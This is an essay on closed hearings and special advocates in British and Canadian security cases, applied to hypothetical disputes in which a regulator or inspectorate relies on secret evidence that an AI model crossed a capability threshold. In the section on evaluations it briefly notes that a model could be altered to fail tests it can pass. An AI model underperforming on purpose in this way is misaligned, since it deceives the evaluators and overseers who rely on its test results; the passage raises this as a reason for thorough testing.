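# Closed hearings and special advocates: could a developer or a state contest secret evidence of AI capability?

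## What a closed hearing is, and why evidence about AI may be secret

In a closed hearing, a court or tribunal considers evidence that one side may not see. Britain and Canada, among other countries, use closed hearings mostly for national security cases, for example when a government wants to deport someone it suspects of terrorism based on information from a secret agent. A special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance, usually reads the secret evidence and argues on behalf of the side that may not see it. Britain first used special advocates in the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal that Parliament created in 1997.

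Evidence about artificial intelligence (AI) could raise the same difficulty. Some developers and governments now set levels of AI ability at which a model triggers a duty, a restriction or a halt. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a US presidential order issued in June, directs officials to set a level for hacking ability through a classified process, in a scheme that developers join voluntarily. Suppose a regulator with stronger powers finds that a company's new model has crossed such a level and orders the company to withdraw it. The evidence is a classified test and a tip from an employee, and the regulator shows the company neither. Or suppose an international inspectorate makes the same finding against a state, based on another state's spying. The company or the state may be sure the finding is wrong. It has the model and probably knows it better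 than anyone else, but it cannot tell which claim it has to rebut.

### The terms

Closed material is evidence that the judge and the special advocate see but the party it counts against does not. The employee's tip would be closed material if the judge read it and the company did not. Open material is the evidence and reasons that the party may see, such as a published test score or a letter setting out the regulator's grounds. The excluded party is the person, company or state that may not see the closed material. In this example, it is the company that has to withdraw its model.

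A closed material procedure is a hearing in which the court may rely on evidence that one party is not allowed to see. In a deportation case, for example, the judge might send the man and his lawyers out of the room before an intelligence officer gives evidence. Tomkins (2014), in *Justice and Security in the United Kingdom*, describes the British version. The government sorts its evidence into an open bundle, which it serves on everybody, and a closed bundle, which it serves only on the special advocate and, where appropriate, the court. At the end the judge writes an open judgment and a closed one. The excluded party never reads the closed judgment, so it may lose without learning the whole reason. It also does not see the closed witnesses or documents, or hear the other side's arguments about them, as Lord Dyson noted in the UK Supreme Court's *Al Rawi and others v The Security Service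 and others* (2011), a damages claim by men who had been prisoners at Guantánamo Bay and elsewhere.

In a private hearing, the press and the public leave, but both parties stay and keep all their rights. A closed hearing also excludes one of the parties. Lord Dyson thought that taking away a party's right to take part in its own trial was quite different from giving up publicity where justice requires it.

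The special advocate argues that the government should disclose more of the closed material to the excluded party, and contests whatever stays closed. The advocate does not take instructions from that party, and the rules severely restrict contact between them once the advocate has received the closed material. In the AI example, the special advocate could point out to the judge that the dates in the employee's tip do not fit the company's published records, but could not ask the company's engineers whether the tip was plausible.

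A gist is a summary of closed material that the excluded party receives so that it can answer the case. The idea is older than the special advocate. *Secret Evidence and the Due Process of Terrorist Detentions* (Barak-Erez and Waxman, 2009) cites earlier cases unrelated to terrorism. In 1955 the US Supreme Court held that the Justice Department owed a conscientious objector a fair summary of its report on him. In a 1970 case about British gambling licences, Lord Denning allowed the licensing board to withhold its informants' reports, but required it to tell the applicant its impressions "so that he can disabuse them". In an AI case, the company might be told that its model wrote working attack code for a type of industrial control system in a majority of attempts, but not be given the code or the tester's name. A notice that the model "crossed the threshold" would be much less useful, since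 the company could only deny it.

### Three ways to handle secret evidence

A court can exclude the evidence. In Britain it does this under public interest immunity, and then neither the parties nor the judge can rely on the evidence. A minister or another public authority first asks whether disclosure would carry a real risk of serious harm to an important public interest, then weighs that harm against the public interest in disclosure. The court makes the final decision, and considers whether it could release the document with parts blacked out. Judges did not always have that power. When a submarine sank during tests and killed 99 people on board, their families sued the manufacturer for negligent design, and the Admiralty certified that the plans had to stay secret. The House of Lords held in 1942 that courts could not question such a certificate. The claim went ahead without the plans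 and failed.

Leaving secret evidence out of a case treats both sides alike, at least on paper. The government's barrister in *Al Rawi* complained that it also makes a wrong result more likely, because the judge decides without all the facts, and that the side holding the documents still knows what they contain. Sometimes the case can't be tried at all without the evidence. In 2001, the Court of Appeal threw out an informer's claim for payment he said the police owed him, because no judge could try it fairly without confidential police information. If a regulator's case against an AI model rested entirely on secret tests, the regulator would probably lose, which would be a bad outcome if the tests were right. Leaving out secret evidence can also hurt the developer, because it would exclude a test showing that the model lacked the capability in question.

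Another way is to show the evidence to cleared counsel, a party's own lawyer who holds a security clearance and may see secret evidence under conditions. A lawyer for an AI company might read the classified test report in a secure room and promise not to tell the company what it contained. Courts in the United States use cleared counsel. English judges have disagreed about a similar device, the "confidentiality ring". Tomkins notes that a 2012 ruling allowed it and a 2013 ruling did not. The advantage over a special advocate is that the client chooses the lawyer, who works for the client. However, the lawyer still cannot ask the client about the secret evidence. A state accused by an international body would have a further problem, because its rivals' intelligence services are unlikely to clear its lawyers.

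The remaining option is the closed material procedure, which keeps the evidence in the case but excludes the other party from the room. Britain's *Justice and Security Act 2013* made the procedure generally available in civil cases. According to the Act's official notes, the government wanted it because the facts of many cases involving national security cannot be fully established without sensitive material. A special advocate is meant to reduce the unfairness (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021). Lord Dyson, who refused to let judges adopt the procedure in ordinary damages claims without Parliament's authority, called it in many ways "the very antithesis" of public interest immunity. He also doubted that the parties would be on equal terms when choosing between the two, since the party with the secret documents knows whether they help its case and the opponent has to guess.

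A court that excludes secret evidence may decide wrongly because it never saw something true. Hearing the evidence in closed session lets the court see it, but the court may then rely on a mistake that nobody who knew better had the chance to correct. How serious this second risk is for AI depends on what kind of evidence a finding about a model contains.

### How someone decides that a model has crossed a threshold

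A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, usually a set of tasks with a scoring rule. An evaluator might set up fifty computer systems with known weaknesses and count how many the model breaks into.

The score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and computing budget that the tester uses to bring out the model's best performance. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind describe the aim as finding the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort. They cite 2024 work by Glazunov and Brand, who raised performance on CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests, by up to 20 times, partly by giving the model tools and letting it reason in steps. Two honest testers could come to opposite conclusions about the same model if only one of them made those improvements. There is also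 no agreed stopping point, because, as the Google DeepMind researchers acknowledge, someone can always improve the result a little more. They leave open how much effort is appropriate.

Elicitation, or hard probing, also helps to rule out cheating, since somebody may have altered a model so that it fails a test it could pass. A developer's own low score will therefore not settle a dispute by itself.

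A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that triggers a duty, a restriction or a halt when a model reaches it. OpenAI has two, High and Critical, whose definitions are quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A Critical capability presents "a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector". Test scores are compared with "indicative thresholds", levels of performance that show that a model *may* have reached a capability threshold, and somebody must then judge whether it has. The paper gives OpenAI's framework 10% for expressing its risk tolerance in numbers, because the framework attaches no probabilities to the harms and describes them vaguely.

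A developer that wants to contest a finding can challenge the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation, or the step from a score to a phrase like "meaningful risk", and it needs to see different documents for each. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty that would avoid part of this dispute by limiting computation instead of ability. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A limit on computation is easier to define, but accusers would still have to prove that a hidden training run happened.

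### Why the evidence may be secret

The record of a successful test may contain dangerous technical content, such as a working program for breaking into a power company's network or steps for making a pathogen more contagious. Keeping this content secret protects the public, but there is often little reason to keep it from the developer, which can get the same answer by questioning its own model. In those cases, a private hearing with the developer present would protect the content as well as a closed one.

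A private company acting alone is poorly placed to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons, because it may not employ anyone who can recognise a correct one. In April 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and national laboratories to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic did not disclose the pilot programme's findings because the testing was so sensitive.

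The nuclear agency found a way round this that looks much like a gist. According to Anthropic, the agency's staff spent a year probing Claude models, then gave the company a list of warning signs for telling worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine. The list was at a classification level the company could receive. Anthropic used it to build a program that sorts conversations and tested the program on hundreds of invented ones. The agency confirmed that the results matched the expected labels. This kept both the agency's classified information and Anthropic's user data private. But the two were partners with the same aim, and an agency accusing the company of something would have less reason to write such a helpful list.

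Other evidence is secret because disclosing it would expose test questions or trade secrets. A developer that sees the questions can train its next model to answer them or to fail them, and either way the score then proves little. Testing methods may also be private. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which examined the technical report that Anthropic published with two models in 2026, found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results. Some depend on internal testing frameworks, proprietary methods, large amounts of computing power or settings that the company does not offer to the public. Simula noted that similar practices are common in the industry. A developer would face the same difficulty if a regulator tested its model with private methods.

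Trade secrets can belong to either side. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explores ways to check that states keep to AI rules while protecting models, data and code from theft. In that setting, the state under inspection wants secrecy. Commercial secrecy alone would be a weak ground for a closed hearing in a British civil court, because the 2013 Act covers only material whose disclosure would damage national security. A regulator that wanted to keep its test questions secret would have to show that leaking them would damage national security as well as spoil an expensive test.

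An intelligence source is the hardest secret to work around. Barak-Erez and Waxman give the examples of an informant high up in a terrorist organisation and a foreign service whose government cannot admit that it is helping. Findings about AI may rely on similar sources, because research leaves few physical traces. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), data centres and chips are the only inputs with a notable footprint, and research needs relatively few chips. The paper proposes measures including anonymous channels for whistleblowers, interviews with people close to researchers, and financial intelligence on chip rentals and hiring. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence among six ways to verify an agreement, but list the drawback that it is harder for third parties to check.

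An accused developer may already know the dangerous content, in which case the main thing left to keep from it is the source. Not knowing the source matters less when it is a machine. A company has nothing to add about the satellite that photographed its building, and Lord Dyson accepted that a special advocate loses little when the client knows nothing about the matter. If the company is told that the building is supposed to hold twenty thousand AI chips, it can open the building to inspection. But if the source is an employee, the company might know that the person had a grudge or never had access to the project, and it cannot say so without knowing who the person is. The special advocate knows the name but cannot ask the company about it. Even a gist of the evidence may reveal too much if only three people attended the meeting that the employee described.

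The stakes would be even higher for a state under the draft treaty, because development that breaks the treaty's limits without authorisation automatically counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. The state's whole defence might therefore be that the training run never took place. If the evidence for the run were an intercepted message that the state was not allowed to see, it could deny the run but could not explain the message.

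## 1984 to 2005: how special advocates came to be used in Britain

Britain borrowed the idea of the special advocate from Canada, where lawyers doing similar work could still talk to the person concerned after reading the secret evidence. The Canadian Parliament set up the Security Intelligence Review Committee in 1984 to oversee the country's new intelligence service. The Committee also heard complaints from individuals, such as people the government had refused a security clearance, and examined cases in which ministers wanted to deport a long-term resident as a security risk. It could read the service's files. When it heard secret evidence, the person concerned had to leave, and the Committee's own lawyers questioned the officials.

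Afterwards those lawyers could go back to the person with questions, as long as they did not reveal what they had read. Suppose a file recorded that a man had attended a meeting in Frankfurt one weekend in May. The lawyer could ask him about all his travel that year, and he might produce a hospital record showing that he had spent that weekend in Toronto. The lawyer had to mix the important question in with others so that the man would not guess what was in the file. The lawyers worked for the Committee, though, and did not owe the man the duties a lawyer owes a client. In deportation cases the Committee only reported to the government, which made the decision.

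### The Chahal case and the 1997 Act

Britain had a much weaker system. From the early 1970s, the Home Secretary let people facing deportation on national security grounds appear before a panel of three advisers, known as the "Three Wise Men". *Secret Evidence* (2009), by the British law reform and human rights organisation JUSTICE, describes the panel. The person could speak and call witnesses but had no right to a lawyer. The Home Secretary decided how much of the case to disclose, kept the panel's advice secret and could ignore it.

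Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh from India who had come to Britain in 1971, went through this procedure. The government accused him of supporting violence against the Indian authorities, including a plot to kill Rajiv Gandhi during Gandhi's visit to London. It did not claim he was a direct threat to Britain. The English courts could do little for him because they did not see the secret material either. Lord Justice Staughton said in 1995 that the judges could not review the evidence and had to accept that it justified the Home Secretary's conclusions.

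In *Chahal v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain could not send Chahal to India, where he faced a real risk of torture. It also held that the procedure had denied him the right to have a court decide whether his detention was lawful and the right to an effective remedy. The panel could not take the place of a court because it could only advise. The judges accepted that a government might have to rely on confidential material, but not that it could escape the control of the courts whenever it mentioned national security.

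The judges added that there were ways to protect intelligence sources and still give the individual "a substantial measure of procedural justice". Outside groups that had joined the case told them about Canada. The judges described a Canadian hearing at which a security-cleared lawyer, instructed by the court, takes the place of the excluded party and cross-examines the witnesses. According to JUSTICE, no Canadian court used such a procedure and no Canadian statute authorised it. The judges had apparently combined the secret hearings of Canada's Federal Court with the Committee's use of its own lawyers. They also did not say whether the lawyer could speak to the excluded party, so Britain's later ban on such contact did not come from Strasbourg.

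Parliament passed the Special Immigration Appeals Commission Act the following year, and MPs from all sides praised it. The government also had in mind a second case, in the European Union's court, about EU citizens who had no proper appeal when Britain excluded them on security grounds. Parliament gave the new Commission the power to read secret intelligence and to overrule the Home Secretary. One of the first special advocates later told the Canadian House of Commons that the Commission was really a court, in which a High Court judge sat with an immigration judge and a third member who usually had a security background.

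### A case before the Commission, step by step

In 1999 the Commission heard its first appeal, brought by Shafiq ur Rehman, a Muslim cleric who lived in the Midlands with his family. The Home Secretary had written to him that, according to confidential sources, he was involved with a Pakistani organisation called Markaz Dawa al Rishad, and that his presence endangered national security.

*The Special Immigration Appeals Commission (Procedure) Rules 2003* required the Home Secretary to notify a law officer, who in England is the Attorney General, once someone appealed, unless the Home Secretary did not intend to contest the appeal or to withhold any material. The Attorney General, a member of the government that wanted the appellant deported, then chose and appointed the special advocate. The Home Secretary could not rely on closed material until an advocate was in place. The title of Eric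 Metcalfe's paper for JUSTICE (2004), "Representative but not responsible", sums up the advocate's position towards the appellant.

The Home Secretary next served an open statement of his case. Rehman learned from the statement he received that the government linked the organisation to a militant group that had attacked the Indian authorities in Kashmir, and that it accused him of recruiting and raising money for that group. An appellant could answer with his own evidence, and the Home Secretary could reply. The appellant's own lawyers handled this part of the case. The 1997 Act did not give appellants legal aid, although voluntary organisations could receive money to represent them.

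At this stage the special advocate had seen only the open material and could talk freely to the appellant. Neil Garnham, a special advocate, described such meetings to MPs in evidence published in the House of Commons Constitutional Affairs Committee's *The operation of the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC)* (2005). In one case he visited a man in Belmarsh prison and consulted the man's solicitors and barristers several times, so he knew the outline of the defence before he saw any secret material. However, an advocate could not yet know which facts would matter. If the secret file concerned one weekend in May, neither he nor the appellant had any reason to discuss that weekend.

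The government served the closed material only once the advocate confirmed he was ready for it. After that, the appellant could still send him messages, but the advocate could not reply or ask anything without the Commission's permission. He had to apply in writing, and the Home Secretary could object. The Department for Constitutional Affairs' *Government Response to the Constitutional Affairs Select Committee's Report* (2005) noted that advocates had obtained permission in a number of cases to pass on legal points and facts that would not damage national security. It conceded that applying might require an advocate to reveal his thinking to the Home Secretary, the opposing party. Garnham had recently put questions to an appellant's solicitors through the Commission, but told MPs that there could be no real back-and-forth.

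The special advocate then tried to get more of the closed material released. The Home Secretary had first chosen what to withhold, and the Commission could overrule him if it was satisfied that disclosure would not be contrary to the public interest. Unlike a judge deciding a claim of public interest immunity, the Commission did not weigh the harm from disclosure against the harm to a fair hearing. The government argued that weighing the two would often force it to withdraw its evidence and perhaps abandon the case, leaving a dangerous person in the country. If the Commission ordered disclosure, the Home Secretary could still refuse, but the Commission could then stop him from relying on the material.

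An advocate's strongest argument was often that the material was no longer secret. Martin Chamberlain, who gave evidence alongside Garnham, said that some of it had already come out in criminal trials abroad. The advocates suspected there was more, but they did not know which trials to look for and lacked the staff to search.

The Commission sometimes compromised between open and closed hearings. Sir Brian Barder, a former ambassador who sat on Rehman's case, recalled that the government wanted to present several intelligence reports in closed session. The Commission decided that, with the press and public out of the room, it could safely disclose the less sensitive ones to Rehman and his lawyers if they promised not to repeat what they heard.

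In the open hearing the appellant's own barrister could question the government's witness, but the answers might be of little use. The government accused Mahmoud Abu Rideh of obtaining false documents and helping volunteers travel to training camps in Afghanistan. His barrister, Ben Emmerson, asked an officer of the Security Service (MI5) what "helping to facilitate travel" meant. The officer replied that all the evidence on this was closed, as was the evidence on the false documents. Emmerson then asked about Abu Rideh's visit to two terrorism suspects in prison. Abu Rideh said that he had never met the men before and had given a lift to the wife of one of them, who was a friend of his wife. The officer could not say in open session whether the government accepted this. In its open judgment, the Commission accepted that he had not known the men before the visit, but it dismissed his appeal.

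In the closed hearing the special advocate faced the government's lawyers alone. He could cross-examine witnesses, call evidence and make submissions. The main witness was often the MI5 officer responsible for the file, who might be relaying second- or third-hand reports from colleagues and informants. In a 2003 case the Commission said that the investigators had sometimes failed to follow up an obvious line of inquiry. They were used to dealing with suspicion and had not been trying to prove anything. The Commission said these omissions could reduce the weight of some of the points that had made them suspicious.

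From 2003 the Commission wrote an open judgment and, if it could not give all its reasons there, a closed one for the Home Secretary and the special advocate. In one open judgment it admitted that its reasons were sparse because the decisive material was mainly closed. An appellant could appeal to the Court of Appeal only on a point of law. The public could not easily check the open part of a case either. According to Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, a minister declined to give MPs the transcripts of the open sessions in the detention cases because they contained sensitive details about the appellants.

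### What special advocates achieved

Rehman won at first. The Commission allowed his appeal because it was not satisfied that he had recruited anyone for militant training or raised money for the militant group. His success is a limited test of special advocates, because much of the evidence against him was open and his own lawyers could answer it.

The Court of Appeal and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overturned the decision. They held that the Commission had defined national security too narrowly and had asked the wrong question about proof. A court can ask whether a past event probably happened, but Lord Hoffmann said that the government's claim was about future risk, which judges could not assess by deciding separately whether each allegation had been proved. Judges also had to give great weight to the Home Secretary's view. An appellant could therefore disprove several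 allegations and still lose. The Home Office eventually withdrew the deportation order, so Rehman stayed in Britain.

This ruling matters for AI because a capability threshold may also depend on a judgement about risk. If a regulator has to decide whether a model creates a "meaningful risk" of a new kind of attack, a developer might show that two of the five tests were badly run and still not change the result. The court would also need to ask how much of the regulator's judgement rested on those two tests.

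After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament allowed the Home Secretary to detain foreign nationals indefinitely, without charge, if he suspected them of international terrorism and could not deport them. Detainees could appeal to the Commission, where the government had to show only reasonable grounds for suspicion, a test that the Commission's president called "not a demanding standard". Between 2001 and 2004 the Commission upheld the Home Secretary's decision in all but one case.

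The exception was a Libyan known as M, whom the Home Secretary detained in November 2002. M belonged to a group that opposed Colonel Gaddafi. The government did not claim that the group was a current threat to Britain, but said M had links to al-Qaeda. Nearly all the evidence was closed. M thought the result was already decided and told the Commission, through his lawyer, that he would take no further part.

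His special advocate carried on without him. He compared the government's statements with the documents behind them and questioned its witness about the differences. Some of the statements were clearly misleading, and others made sense only on the worst possible view of M. The witness accepted some of these shortcomings. The Commission found "a consistent exaggeration" of how far the documents supported the alleged links, and allowed M's appeal in March 2004. The Court of Appeal read the open and closed material and agreed with the Commission. It said the case showed that special advocates could help detainees "achieve justice".

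M's advocate could do this without M's help because he was comparing one government document with another. An advocate in an AI case could likewise discover that a regulator's summary overstated its own test report. If the report was accurate but the test was badly designed, he would find the flaw much harder to spot, though the developer's engineers might see it at once.

The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, cited M's case in Parliament as evidence that the system was fair. Nine special advocates told MPs that a single success did not prove this. Nicholas Blake, who had been Chahal's barrister before he became a special advocate, later made the same point. M's case does show that an advocate can defeat a weak secret case. It is harder to know how many errors other advocates missed, because the excluded parties who might have noticed them have never read the closed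 judgments.

### The resignations and the committee's report

Barder resigned from the Commission in January 2004. He wrote in *Why I resigned from The Special Immigration Appeals Commission* that he did not feel able to take any further part in its proceedings. He complained elsewhere that the rulings in Rehman's case had put the Commission in a "legal straitjacket".

In December 2004 the House of Lords declared that indefinite detention under the 2001 law was incompatible with the rights to liberty and to freedom from discrimination. The Home Secretary said that he would not release the detainees. Ian Macdonald, a leading immigration barrister, resigned as a special advocate. He told MPs that he had stayed because he hoped to make a difference, but had come to see himself as "some kind of fig-leaf of respectability" for detention without trial. The Lords had not decided whether the use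 of secret evidence was fair, and how much an excluded party must be told remained unsettled until a European ruling in 2009.

Rick Scannell, who had been a special advocate since 1998, resigned in January 2005 for much the same reason. In his letter, which his barristers' chambers, Garden Court Chambers, published as *Rick Scannell resigns from SIAC* (2005), he wrote that he could not in good conscience test the lawfulness of detentions under a law that the House of Lords had condemned. Neither man objected to special advocates as such. Macdonald thought the Commission had been a big improvement in deportation cases, and Scannell called its creation "a progressive measure". Garnham stayed on because he thought he could do more good inside the system than outside it.

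The Constitutional Affairs Committee took evidence from Macdonald, Garnham and others in February and March 2005 and reported in April. Its chairman, Alan Beith, told The Independent that the system lacked "the most basic features that make for a fair trial".

The special advocates said that they lacked help. Garnham described himself as "one man and his dog", trying to analyse a large amount of complex material without a solicitor who could see it or an expert to consult. Lord Bingham made a similar point in the House of Lords in December 2005, in a case about evidence that foreign interrogators might have obtained by torture. All seven judges held that British courts could not use evidence obtained by torture, but four decided that the Commission should admit a statement unless it found that torture had probably produced it. Lord Bingham and two others dissented from that test, arguing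 that the detainee did not know who had made the statement and that the special advocate had no means to investigate. Lord Bingham compared this to blindfolding a man and then setting him a standard that only the sighted could meet.

The other complaint was that special advocates could not discuss the secret evidence with the appellant. Macdonald gave the example of the Tipton Three, British men held at Guantánamo Bay. If one of them were accused in secret evidence of meeting Osama bin Laden at a certain time and place, the special advocate might not know that the man had been working on the checkout at Currys, an electrical shop, that day. The advocate could not ask him, and the man could not offer the information because he did not know the allegation. Macdonald added that ordering the government to hand over evidence that helped the appellant would not solve the problem, since the government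 might not recognise it either.

The MPs recommended that the government reconsider the ban on contact. They also wanted it to give appellants a choice of special advocate, let advocates call on independent experts, and set up a separate office to support the advocates.

The government accepted some of this in its reply of June 2005. It had advertised for more special advocates and received 33 applications. Appellants would be able to choose from a list, but not pick an advocate who had already seen relevant closed material, which could rule out some of the most experienced. The government set up a support office with three security-cleared lawyers, and rejected the larger independent office as too bureaucratic and expensive. Advocates could call experts if the Commission agreed and the experts had clearance, and funding would be decided case by case. Support was still a problem when Sir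 Duncan Ouseley reviewed closed hearings for the government in a report published in 2022, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024).

The government kept the ban on contact, replying that advocates could already apply for permission and could do so more often if they framed their questions carefully. It also said that some appellants had made matters worse by refusing to talk to their advocates while they still could. In one case the Commission had noted that an advocate who did not know the appellant's answer to the open allegations would find it hard to challenge the closed ones. This was a fair point about that case, but it did not help an appellant who had cooperated fully and still could not guess that he needed to mention his job at Currys.

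A lawyer for the Canadian Committee could have asked that man where he had been working. The ability to ask such questions was the main thing Britain lost when it adapted the Canadian practice, though it gained an advocate on the appellant's side and a tribunal that could overrule the minister. Garnham thought these advantages could be combined, at least to some extent. He agreed that any such system needed some restriction on contact, because a careless question could give away a source. But when an MP asked whether a neutral person with no connection to the Home Secretary could supervise conversations between advocates and appellants, he said it might be possible.

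## 2007 to 2026: Canada's security certificates and the advocate who may ask to speak to the client

By 2005, the Canadian lawyers whose work had helped inspire Britain's special advocates no longer took part in Canada's own security deportations. Parliament had moved those cases from the Security Intelligence Review Committee to the Federal Court, in 1988 for foreign nationals and in 2002 for permanent residents. In the Federal Court, nobody represented the person concerned in closed hearings. Such lawyers returned in 2008, after the Supreme Court struck the system down, but they now needed a judge's permission to talk to the person after reading the secret evidence.

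### How a security certificate works

A security certificate is a document in which two ministers declare that a non-citizen may not stay in Canada, for example because of a link to terrorism. The ministers do not have to charge the person with a crime. A Federal Court judge decides whether the certificate is reasonable. The government must show "reasonable grounds to believe" its allegations, meaning an objective basis in compelling and credible information. It does not have to show that they are probably true. If the judge upholds the certificate, it becomes a removal order. Otherwise the judge quashes it.

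Under the old system, the judge heard the secret evidence with only the government's lawyers present. The judge gave the person named in the certificate a summary that left out anything harmful to national security, but could still rely on the omitted evidence. There was no appeal. A foreign national was automatically detained and could not ask for release until 120 days after a judge had upheld the certificate.

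Hassan Almrei, Mohamed Harkat and Adil Charkaoui challenged this system together. Almrei and Harkat were refugees, and Charkaoui was a permanent resident. All three were accused of involvement in terrorism and detained, Almrei in 2001, Harkat in 2002 and Charkaoui in 2003. Almrei was still detained when the court ruled.

### Charkaoui, 2007

In *Charkaoui v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2007), all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the procedure was unconstitutional. Section 7 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms lets the state take away a person's liberty or security only in accordance with the principles of fundamental justice. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that this entitled the three men to a hearing before an independent judge, a decision based on the facts and the law, and a chance to know and answer the case against them. The procedure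 gave them only the first of these.

McLachlin based her explanation on how courts establish facts. In continental Europe the judge often takes charge of gathering the evidence. In Canada the parties do it, and each corrects the other. A judge reviewing a certificate had no power to investigate, and the named person, the only one who might have noticed a mistake, did not know what the evidence was. "How can one meet a case one does not know?" McLachlin asked. Federal Court judges had tried hard to make up for this by questioning witnesses and asking how the intelligence service had obtained its information, but they still saw only what the ministers gave them. They could not ask the named person anything that would reveal a secret, and he could not guess what they needed to hear.

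One of those judges, James Hugessen, had complained publicly in 2002 that a judge who hears only one side lacks the careful preparation and good knowledge of the case that good cross-examination requires. He said he felt "a little bit like a fig leaf". Ian Macdonald used the same image when he resigned as a special advocate in Britain.

The court accepted that Canada had to keep some evidence secret, because the country receives more security intelligence from abroad than it produces, and its allies would send less if Canadian courts disclosed it. But a government that limits a Charter right must interfere with it as little as it reasonably can, and better methods were available. The Committee's lawyers had cross-examined intelligence officers and negotiated the wording of the gist with them, and Britain used special advocates. Nobody explained to the court why Parliament had abandoned the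 Committee's method. The court said the men had to receive either the information or "a substantial substitute" for it, and gave Parliament a year to change the law.

### The 2008 Act

The new Act received royal assent on 14 February 2008, nine days before the one-year deadline. The rules are now in the Government of Canada's *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* (2001), as amended.

The judge must appoint a special advocate in every certificate case, from a list that the Minister of Justice publishes. If the named person asks for a particular lawyer, the judge must agree unless that lawyer would cause unreasonable delay, has a conflict of interest, or knows other secrets and might reveal them by accident. As in Britain, the advocate may contest both the secrecy and the reliability of the closed material, and may cross-examine witnesses in the closed hearing. With the judge's authorisation,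 he may also do anything else necessary to protect the person's interests. The advocate is not the person's own lawyer, but their conversations are legally protected as if he were, so the government cannot make him testify about them.

Once the advocate has received the closed material, he needs the judge's authorisation to communicate about the case with anyone, including the person's own lawyers, and must follow the judge's conditions. The judge can also forbid anyone the advocate talks to from discussing the case with others. The old Committee's lawyers could go back to the person with questions without first persuading a judge.

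Gordon Cameron, an Ottawa lawyer whom the government had put forward as an advocate in two cases, criticised this rule before a parliamentary committee. According to Law Times' *Advocates muzzled, says lawyer*, advocates could not even communicate with the government's lawyers, and Cameron said the advocates were already working out what order to ask the judge for. According to the parliamentary transcript on openparliament.ca, a minister defending the bill answered that an advocate was free to ask the judge for further discussions with the person.

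Cameron also objected that advocates would see only the evidence the government put before the judge. The Government of Canada's *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* (2008), as first passed, did limit them to that evidence. If the intelligence service held a report that cleared the named person but did not file it, the advocate might never learn of it.

### Charkaoui's second appeal and the end of his case

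Four months after the Act passed, the Supreme Court dealt with part of this problem. The government's lawyers had revealed that they had accidentally failed to disclose a summary of two interviews between Charkaoui and officers of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). He asked for the recordings. *2008 SCC 38*, a summary by the Asper Centre, a constitutional rights centre in Toronto, explains that there were none and that CSIS had destroyed its notes.

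The court held that CSIS had to keep its original notes when it investigated a particular person, but it refused to halt the case against Charkaoui. Instead, according to *Charkaoui, Re*, an account of the ruling on the legal database vLex, the government had to give the judge Charkaoui's entire file, and the judge would remove what had to stay secret and pass on the rest. The ministers could also add new evidence at any point.

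The duty to keep notes matters because an officer's summary may be wrong. M's special advocate in Britain could hardly have won if the documents behind the government's statements had not been kept. For an AI model, the equivalent would be the full record of each test run, including the prompts, the settings and the model's answers. If a regulator kept only the score and a report, an advocate could not check whether the scorer had counted a failed attack as a success.

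The following year, the Federal Court judge ordered the ministers to disclose more of their evidence to Charkaoui. They withdrew that evidence instead and conceded that the rest was not enough to support the certificate. The judge quashed the certificate in October 2009, about six years after Charkaoui's arrest. Because the dispute over disclosure ended the case, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

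### Almrei and Harkat

Almrei's case ended two months later, eight years after his arrest. Unlike Charkaoui, he got a decision on the evidence. Justice Richard Mosley found that there had been grounds to regard Almrei as a danger in 2001, but that the government had not shown he still was one. Mosley also found that the ministers and CSIS had failed in their duty to give the court all the relevant information, including information in Almrei's favour. An AI regulator could also rely on outdated evidence, such as a test of an earlier version of a model or one run before the developer added safeguards.

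Some of the evidence against Harkat came from informants, and his special advocates wanted to cross-examine them in secret to test their credibility. The Federal Court refused in 2009. After more than thirty days of open hearings and about seventeen closed ones, it upheld the certificate against him in December 2010.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada (Citizenship and Immigration) v. Harkat* (2014) upheld both the certificate and the 2008 system, but held that the named person must always receive an "incompressible minimum amount of disclosure". The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association's *Secrets, fair play and fighting blindfolded* (2014) explains that he must personally know enough to give meaningful instructions to his own lawyers and meaningful guidance to the special advocates. If the government cannot safely disclose that much, it has to withdraw the evidence, even if its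 case then fails. The court also told judges to step in actively to keep the proceedings fair.

The court said that judges should freely authorise contact with the client and refuse only if the government shows a real risk, rather than a vague worry, that secrets would get out. This makes the Canadian rule more generous than the statute's wording implies, although the advocate must still ask for permission.

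The court was more cautious about informants. A majority held that CSIS informants did not have the automatic anonymity that Canadian law gives police informers, and that a judge could let special advocates question them, but only as a last resort. The judges worried that informants who had been promised secrecy would stop talking to CSIS. In 2015 Parliament gave CSIS informants statutory protection, which undid much of the ruling on informants. This is the least encouraging part of the Canadian record for a developer accused by an employee, because the advocate would probably have to challenge the tip without questioning the employee.

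In the Canadian Council for Refugees' *Supreme Court Harkat decision maintains fundamentally unfair process for non-citizens* (2014), the council and another campaign group said that the ruling left in place "a fundamentally unfair process". By then Harkat's case had lasted about twelve years, but it had not settled whether Canada could send him to Algeria, where he said he would face torture. Several years later he was still in Ottawa fighting removal. Much of the delay in all three cases came from challenges to the system itself, which later cases would not have to repeat. But even if an AI company won after only two years of contesting a ban, few customers would probably still want the model.

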